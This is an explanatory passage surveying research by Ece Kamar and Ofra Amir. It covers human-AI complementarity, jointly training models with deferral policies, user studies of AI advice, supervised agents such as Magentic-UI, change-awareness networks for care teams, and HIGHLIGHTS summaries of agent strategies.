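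Kamar also applied her ideas outside the laboratory while still a student. According to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, she developed a prototype ride-sharing system for Microsoft employees. Her thesis reports testing the approach on real-world data. Ride-sharing posed an added difficulty because drivers and passengers are self-interested and need a reason to cooperate.

### Why the more accurate model can be the worse partner

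At Microsoft, Kamar turned to a different kind of teamwork, in which a machine and a person divide a set of cases between them. The aim is human-AI complementarity, which means that the two together do better than either alone. A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of whether it will achieve this.

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 cases right. Model A gets 90 right, and its 10 errors are all among the 20 cases the person gets wrong. Model B gets 85 right, and its 15 errors are all among the 80 cases the person gets right. If every case goes to whichever partner can answer it, the team with A scores 90, because both partners fail on the same 10 cases, while the team with B scores 100, because the partners never fail on the same case.

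This depends on knowing where to send each case. If a coin toss decides, the expected score is 85 with A and 82.5 with B, so A, the more accurate model, is the better partner. The model and the method of dividing the work therefore have to suit each other.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained the two together. The usual approach is to train a model to be as accurate as possible on its own and then decide when it should consult a person. Their approach adjusts the model and the consulting policy at the same time to reduce the team's loss, which in one version is

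ℓ(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q.

Here y is the correct answer, h is the person's answer and m is the model's. The number q, between 0 and 1, expresses how strongly the system favours asking the person. The cost of asking is c, and ℓ measures the error in the combined answer. When q is close to 1, the model's answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates the model's limited capacity on cases where the team will rely on its answer.

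Another version estimates what the person would say, how much that answer would improve the decision, and whether the improvement justifies asking. This closely resembles the rule for asking questions in Kamar's thesis. But Wilder and his co-authors trace it to a 2012 paper on crowdsourcing by Kamar, Severin Hacker and Horvitz, and they cite nothing by Grosz.

They first tested the methods on Galaxy Zoo, a project where volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. They treated one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 as the correct one. With the simplest model of the second version, joint training reduced the combined penalty for errors and consultations by an average of 39% across the consultation penalties tested. With larger models, the average reduction was about 9%. In one class, the jointly trained model made more errors than the conventional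 model when working alone but fewer when paired with the person, much like model B.

The second test used 127 images of lymph node tissue that pathologists had checked for spreading breast cancer while working under time pressure. More than 68% of their errors fell within a group containing 10% of the images. In that group, the conventional model had an error rate of 29% and the jointly trained model made no errors. However, the jointly trained model made more errors than the conventional one where the pathologists were almost always right. Joint training reduced overall loss by only about 2% in this case, though the reduction reached 20% for one of the simplest models. It also helped more when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as costly as a false alarm.

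The galaxy improvements were statistically significant, but some of the cancer results were not, because there were so few tissue images. The gains also shrank as the models grew, so they may be small for a model with ample capacity and data. The researchers used answers people had already given instead of having people work with either system, so the tests could not show whether users would grow careless, resent being asked questions or be swayed by the machine.

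*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from predicting an answer to choosing a course of action. Its method also covers teams of several people with different strengths.

### Tests with people

In many workplaces an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu, Kamar and colleagues asked whether explaining the advice makes such teams more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was usually far better than the people. In one, people working alone identified 51% of deceptive hotel reviews correctly, the AI 87% and the team about 75%, so letting the AI decide alone would have helped more than explaining its advice.

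Bansal and his colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 users judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The review tasks offered a bonus for high accuracy, which people could not earn by simply copying the AI.

The teams did better than either partner alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. Adding an explanation gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations written by an expert did no better. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right but made them more likely to accept it when it was wrong. The researchers also tried arguing for a second answer whenever the AI was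 unsure. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice but did not significantly improve their scores.

These experiments show that complementarity is possible when researchers set up conditions that allow it. To examine how often it occurs, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creating content. It also tended to help where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better.

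This contradicts what Kamar had told Halmi, that people and machines together would be more effective, efficient and reliable than either alone. Her claim is wrong as a prediction about every pairing, but it is still reasonable as a design goal, because most of the pooled experiments used models that nobody had trained to complement a person. The experiments also predate current AI systems, which outperform people on many more tasks. That makes it harder for a person to improve on the AI's decisions, though a weaker partner can still help if it makes different errors.

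*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) reports a newer experiment in which people did not have to judge when the AI was right. An AI agent shortened the list of moves available in a game about containing wildfires, and people chose from what remained. Among 1,600 participants, those with this support did about 30% better than those playing alone and just over 2% better than the AI agent alone. The small gain over the agent demonstrates complementarity, because people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

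### Supervising agents

According to Microsoft, Kamar is now a Distinguished Scientist and managing director of its AI Frontiers lab. The lab develops AI models and agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. One of its best-known products is AutoGen, an open-source tool in which one agent divides a problem into steps and assigns each step to another agent suited to it.

In Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents* (2024), Kamar said that people must oversee agents and be able to correct them until the agents perform almost perfectly. She estimated that the best agents could then reliably do 30% to 35% of the tasks her lab gave them, compared with about 85% for a person. She also wanted agents to remember feedback, because people learn to trust a partner that does a task the way they asked last time. In a later interview with Microsoft, she called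 for "informed trust", meaning that a user knows enough about an agent's work to step in. For example, a user who sees an agent's plan might ask to do its database step with the agent, or might stop the plan.

Her lab built these ideas into Magentic-UI, a research prototype released in 2025 for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The user and the system agree on a plan before work starts, and the user can take over at any point. The system asks for approval before actions that may be hard to undo. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), including Kamar, report that help from a simulated user raised the system's success rate on a set of general assistant tasks from about 30% to 52%. The simulated user had extra information about each task, so the result shows what well-informed help can add, but not how well real people would supervise.

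Magentic-UI uses developers' settings and a language model's judgement to decide when to ask for approval. In Kamar's thesis, agents instead calculated the expected gain from each interruption. That calculation is difficult when an agent can attempt almost any task and nobody has listed the possible recipes for completing it.

The lab is also studying agents that interact with each other. In Microsoft Research's outlook for 2026, Kamar's colleague Saleema Amershi describes marketplaces in which agents negotiate and trade on behalf of people and organisations. In her early models, Kamar assumed that partners were truthful and agreed on what counts as success, but agents in a marketplace may not be truthful or share the same goals.

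## Amir: sharing information in care teams and explaining agents

Kamar's agents could calculate whether a message was worth sending because they had a list of what their partner might be doing. Ofra Amir, who completed her doctorate with Grosz in 2017 and then moved to the Technion in Israel, studied teams in which nobody has such a list, mainly those caring for children with several chronic conditions. She later studied how to show people what an artificial agent is likely to do.

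### Care teams at Stanford

In *From Care Plans to Care Coordination* (2015), Amir, Grosz and colleagues report on ten months of interviews and observation, mostly at a clinic for complex cases at Stanford's Lucile Packard Children's Hospital. The 34 participants were 13 parents, eight physical and occupational therapists, four primary care doctors, four medical specialists and five other staff, including a social worker and a care coordinator. The researchers interviewed most of them individually or in groups, and watched two of the doctors and the coordinator at work.

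They found five features that together make this teamwork hard to coordinate:

- Nobody is in charge, so the team has to agree on its goals by consensus.
- The teamwork is loosely coupled, but one provider's treatment can still interfere with another's.
- The work lasts for months or years, during which the child's condition changes.
- Providers keep revising their own parts of the plan and rarely, if ever, meet as a whole team.
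- They work on different time scales. A therapist may see the child three times a week and a specialist twice a year.

The clinic held meetings to make joint plans, but one specialist called them "totally not scalable". Parents ended up carrying messages between doctors. Sending everyone everything didn't help either, because a doctor had to read a colleague's whole treatment plan to find the relevant part. Senders also couldn't tell whether anyone had read what they sent, so the team had no reliable way to form a mutual belief.

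Amir and her colleagues analysed these problems with SharedPlans, which they preferred to rival theories because it allows plans to be partial and change. Suppose a gastroenterologist decides that a child should start eating by mouth instead of through a tube. Because she intends that her colleagues succeed, she must tell the nutritionist and the occupational therapist, who also work on feeding. She should tell the respiratory therapist too, because breathing and feeding often interact. But she can do this only if she knows enough about the others' work to see the connection, and the interviews showed that providers usually didn't.

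The interviews do not show how often such failures happen or whether other hospitals have the same difficulties. They do show why Kamar's method, or a similar one that Amir had published with Grosz and Roni Stern in 2014, would not transfer easily. Such methods need a list of possible recipes, which nobody could have supplied because the Stanford teams agreed at most on broad goals and never wrote out a detailed long-term plan. Any list would also have gone out of date as each provider changed treatments between the others' appointments.

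### Mutual influence potential networks

Amir, Grosz and Gajos proposed a way around this in *Mutual Influence Potential Networks* (2016). A neurologist may change a child's prescription many times, but she will probably keep treating seizures, and her treatments will keep affecting the same colleagues. A system that records what people change over time can therefore learn who works on what and which tasks belong together.

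The network has one node for each person and one for each object they work on, such as a paragraph or an item in a care plan. It has no direct links between people. When someone finishes a session, the system strengthens the link between that person and each object they changed, and the link between each pair of those objects. In the first version, each of these links grows by 1. A later version adds more for larger changes and lets links weaken when nobody renews them.

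When someone returns to the work, the system gives each object that others have changed a score:

score(o) = α·C(o) + β₁·P(o, person) + β₂·P(o, focus).

C(o) is the total weight of the links at object o, a measure of its general importance to the team. P(o, person) is how close the object is to the person in the network, and P(o, focus) is how close it is to whatever the person is working on now, if the system has that information. The numbers α, β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts. The system shows only the few objects with the highest scores, to avoid overwhelming the reader.

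Closeness depends on shared neighbours. For two nodes x and y,

P(x, y) = Σ 1/log w(u),

where the sum covers every node u that has links to both, and w(u) is the total weight of the links at u. A shared neighbour with many strong links counts for less because it says little about any one connection.

Suppose a family wants to take their child to Disneyland, an example from the Stanford research. The plan includes adjusting the seizure medication, changing the feeding schedule and arranging portable oxygen. A lung specialist changed the feeding schedule and the oxygen in one session, and later changed the oxygen again. Since then, a neurologist has changed the medication four times and a nutritionist has changed the feeding schedule once. When the lung specialist next opens the plan, the system can show her only one of these changes.

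The feeding schedule has three links of weight 1, to the lung specialist, the nutritionist and the oxygen, so its general importance is 3. The medication has a single link of weight 4. The oxygen is the only node linked to both the lung specialist and the feeding schedule, and its links have a total weight of 3, so the schedule's closeness to the specialist is 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. The medication shares no neighbour with the specialist.

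| Change | General importance | Closeness to the lung specialist | Score with α = 0.1, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding schedule | 3 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Seizure medication | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |

The system shows her the feeding schedule, although the team has worked more on the medication. It has no medical knowledge and linked feeding to breathing only because she once changed both together. If she had only ever changed the oxygen, the system would have shown her the medication. Amir and her co-authors acknowledge that the network has to observe a team for a while before it is useful. They suggest starting it with existing knowledge, for example from a medical database of related conditions.

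### Tests on Wikipedia, simulated agents and student editors

Amir, Grosz and Gajos first tested the system on the revision histories of 24 Wikipedia articles. It had to predict which paragraphs the next editor would change, given the editor's identity and all earlier revisions. To track paragraphs as they moved, they used a method that Amir and Grosz had developed with Gehrmann. Ranking by general importance alone was the most accurate, with 88% of its top five paragraphs correct, compared with 84% for a mixture of importance and closeness to the editor, 81% for closeness alone and 70% for a random choice.

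Tailoring the ranking to the editor made it worse on average, although it helped on eight articles, most of them longer. Amir and her co-authors point out that most Wikipedia editors revise an article only once and rarely divide up the work, which leaves the network with little information about each person. The test also measured what people went on to edit, which is only indirect evidence of what they needed to know.

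A simulation let the researchers define relevance exactly. Five agents took turns colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. Each agent knew which points were connected but not their current colours, and worked mainly on its own cluster. The system had access to the agents' changes but not the connections, and gave each agent information on three points before its turn. A point was relevant to an agent if it was connected to one the agent was about to change.

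When the system knew which point an agent would start with, 40% of its selections were relevant in the first 15 rounds and 69% after that. Amir, Grosz and colleagues report fuller results in *Personalized Change Awareness* (2019), with 72% for this version, 27% for a random choice and 91% for an algorithm that could see the connections. When the system didn't know the starting point, it had to rely on closeness to the agent and reached 46%. That figure depended on how strictly the agents kept to their own clusters, which is mildly encouraging for medicine, where specialists have well-defined roles.

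The 2019 paper also describes an experiment in which eighteen undergraduates, in six teams of three, updated 3,000-word summaries of three news stories: Brexit, the attempted coup in Turkey and the American primaries. Two members of each team covered particular aspects, such as politics and economics, and the third was responsible for the whole document. They worked in turns over seven to ten days, with 12 minutes per story in each session, and could not talk to each other. Team members edited one story with all of their teammates' changes highlighted, one with up to five changes chosen by the network, and one with up to five chosen at random.

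| Average result | Chosen by the network | Random | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload (5 to 35, lower is better) | 18.2 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| News items added, out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Quality of the summary (1 to 3) | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.78 |
| Added items in a poor position | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Added items in conflict with other text | 33% | 30% | 39% |

Showing fewer changes reduced the workload and let people add more news, and a random selection did this as well as the network's. The network's choices led to better summaries than the random ones, by a small but statistically significant margin. People also found the network's choices more helpful on one of two measures, but they didn't significantly prefer any of the three methods overall.

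In their introduction, Amir and her colleagues attribute the better quality to fewer conflicts and repetitions, but their detailed results do not support this. Repetition was equally common with both selections, and conflicts were slightly less common with the random one. The network mainly helped people put new material in the right place. In a care team, avoiding conflicts would matter more.

Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 paper reports a test with a care team. In 2016 Amir and her co-authors wrote that they were adding the method to a system they had built to monitor the care plans of children with complex conditions. To use it, a team would need a shared record of everyone's changes, but many of the Stanford providers worked for different organisations and could not open each other's notes. Leaving out a change is also riskier in medicine than in a news summary.

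### When a learning agent should ask for help

While still a student, Amir also worked with Kamar, Grosz and Andrey Kolobov of Microsoft on how a person might teach an artificial agent. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues consider an agent that learns by trial and error and a more experienced teacher who can tell it what to do a limited number of times. Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor had shown in 2013 that such advice works well if the teacher saves it for important moments. They defined the importance of a situation s as

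I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in that situation. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9, the importance is 1 and the choice hardly matters. If they are worth 10 and −50, the importance is 60.

Torrey and Taylor's teacher had to watch constantly to catch these moments, which a person could hardly do. Amir and her co-authors split the job, so that the student asks for attention when it estimates that the situation is important. The teacher then checks this against its better estimates and gives advice if the student is about to make a mistake. In the game Pac-Man, the student learned about as well this way as under constant watch, and the number of moments that needed the teacher's attention fell from 72,382 to 64,711. Asking at random was less effective, so the student's estimates were useful even though they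 produced many false alarms.

The saving in attention was only 11%, and the teaching lasted for 140 games instead of 90. When the student had practised alone for 300 games beforehand instead of 100, the saving rose to about 92,000 moments of attention, and the teaching lasted only ten games longer than under constant watch. Longer teaching may not matter to someone sitting in a self-driving car anyway, but it would matter to an expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot. The teacher in these experiments was another program, so they did not test how people would respond to the requests.

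### HIGHLIGHTS

At the Technion, Amir used the same measure of importance to help people understand trained agents. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm that produces a strategy summary, a short selection of an agent's behaviour chosen to show a person how the agent acts. Most explanation methods at the time accounted for a single decision, while a summary gives an impression of the agent's whole strategy.

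The algorithm runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of every situation. It keeps the five most important so far, dropping the least important of them when it finds one that ranks higher. Each becomes a clip of 40 steps, including ten after the critical moment, so the viewer can see what led up to it and what the agent did. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that the summary doesn't fill up with nearly identical escapes.

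Amir and Amir take the measure from research on teaching agents, citing both Torrey and Taylor and Amir's 2016 paper with Kamar and Grosz. The citation of the 2016 paper is the clearest documented link between Amir's doctoral years and her work on explanation. In *Agent Strategy Summarization* (2018), Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne also describe producing strategy summaries as a collaborative process between agents and people.

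Amir and Amir do not mention care teams, so the connection is a reader's inference. Both systems pick a few items for someone without time to look at everything. But the network for care teams chooses different items for different people, whereas HIGHLIGHTS gives everyone the same clips and has no model of what the viewer already knows or needs.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored about 2,260, 2,730 and 3,830 points on average. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for picking the better player. For comparison, they also judged agents from random clips and from the first clips of a game.

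HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.4 compared with random clips, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. It multiplied the odds by 12 compared with clips from the start of play, which were especially misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, both versions of HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips. The more varied version improved on the basic one only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

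### What the clips leave out

A summary of critical moments may give a false idea of how an agent usually behaves. A summary showing five narrow escapes could come from an agent that is constantly in danger or from one that rarely is. Amir and Amir recognised this problem and wrote that a summary should convey how likely each situation is. Their participants sometimes based a choice on a single event, such as seeing an agent get caught by a ghost.

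Random clips represent ordinary play better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries do, yet viewers who saw them made worse choices. This supports using HIGHLIGHTS to decide which of two agents is better. It doesn't show that viewers could predict what an agent would do in ordinary situations or work with it successfully, and Amir and Amir proposed both as future tests.

People may also trust a summary too much. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose correctly between the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training, but it didn't make them more confident than random clips did. In the second, the more varied summaries made people more confident about the easiest pair without making them significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers think they have seen enough because they don't know what is missing. The experiments show that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but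 they did not test whether people would rely on an agent when they shouldn't. Similarly, Bansal and his colleagues found that explanations of single answers made people more likely to accept some wrong answers.

The measure of importance has two problems. If an agent can choose between two good actions worth 10 and an absurd one worth −50, the situation scores 60 even though the bad action is easy to avoid. The measure also relies on the agent's own estimates, and a poor agent may not recognise a dangerous situation. In the teaching experiments, a more experienced teacher corrected the student's false alarms, but HIGHLIGHTS has no such check. This may be why viewers clearly preferred its summaries to random clips only for the best of the three agents, though the weaker agents also had fewer skills to show.

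Separate summaries also make two agents awkward to compare, because the clips may show them in quite different situations. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) argue that existing methods are limited for such comparisons and base their summaries on disagreements between the agents' strategies. Amir and Amir had suggested this in 2018, since someone choosing between two agents mainly needs to see where they would act differently.
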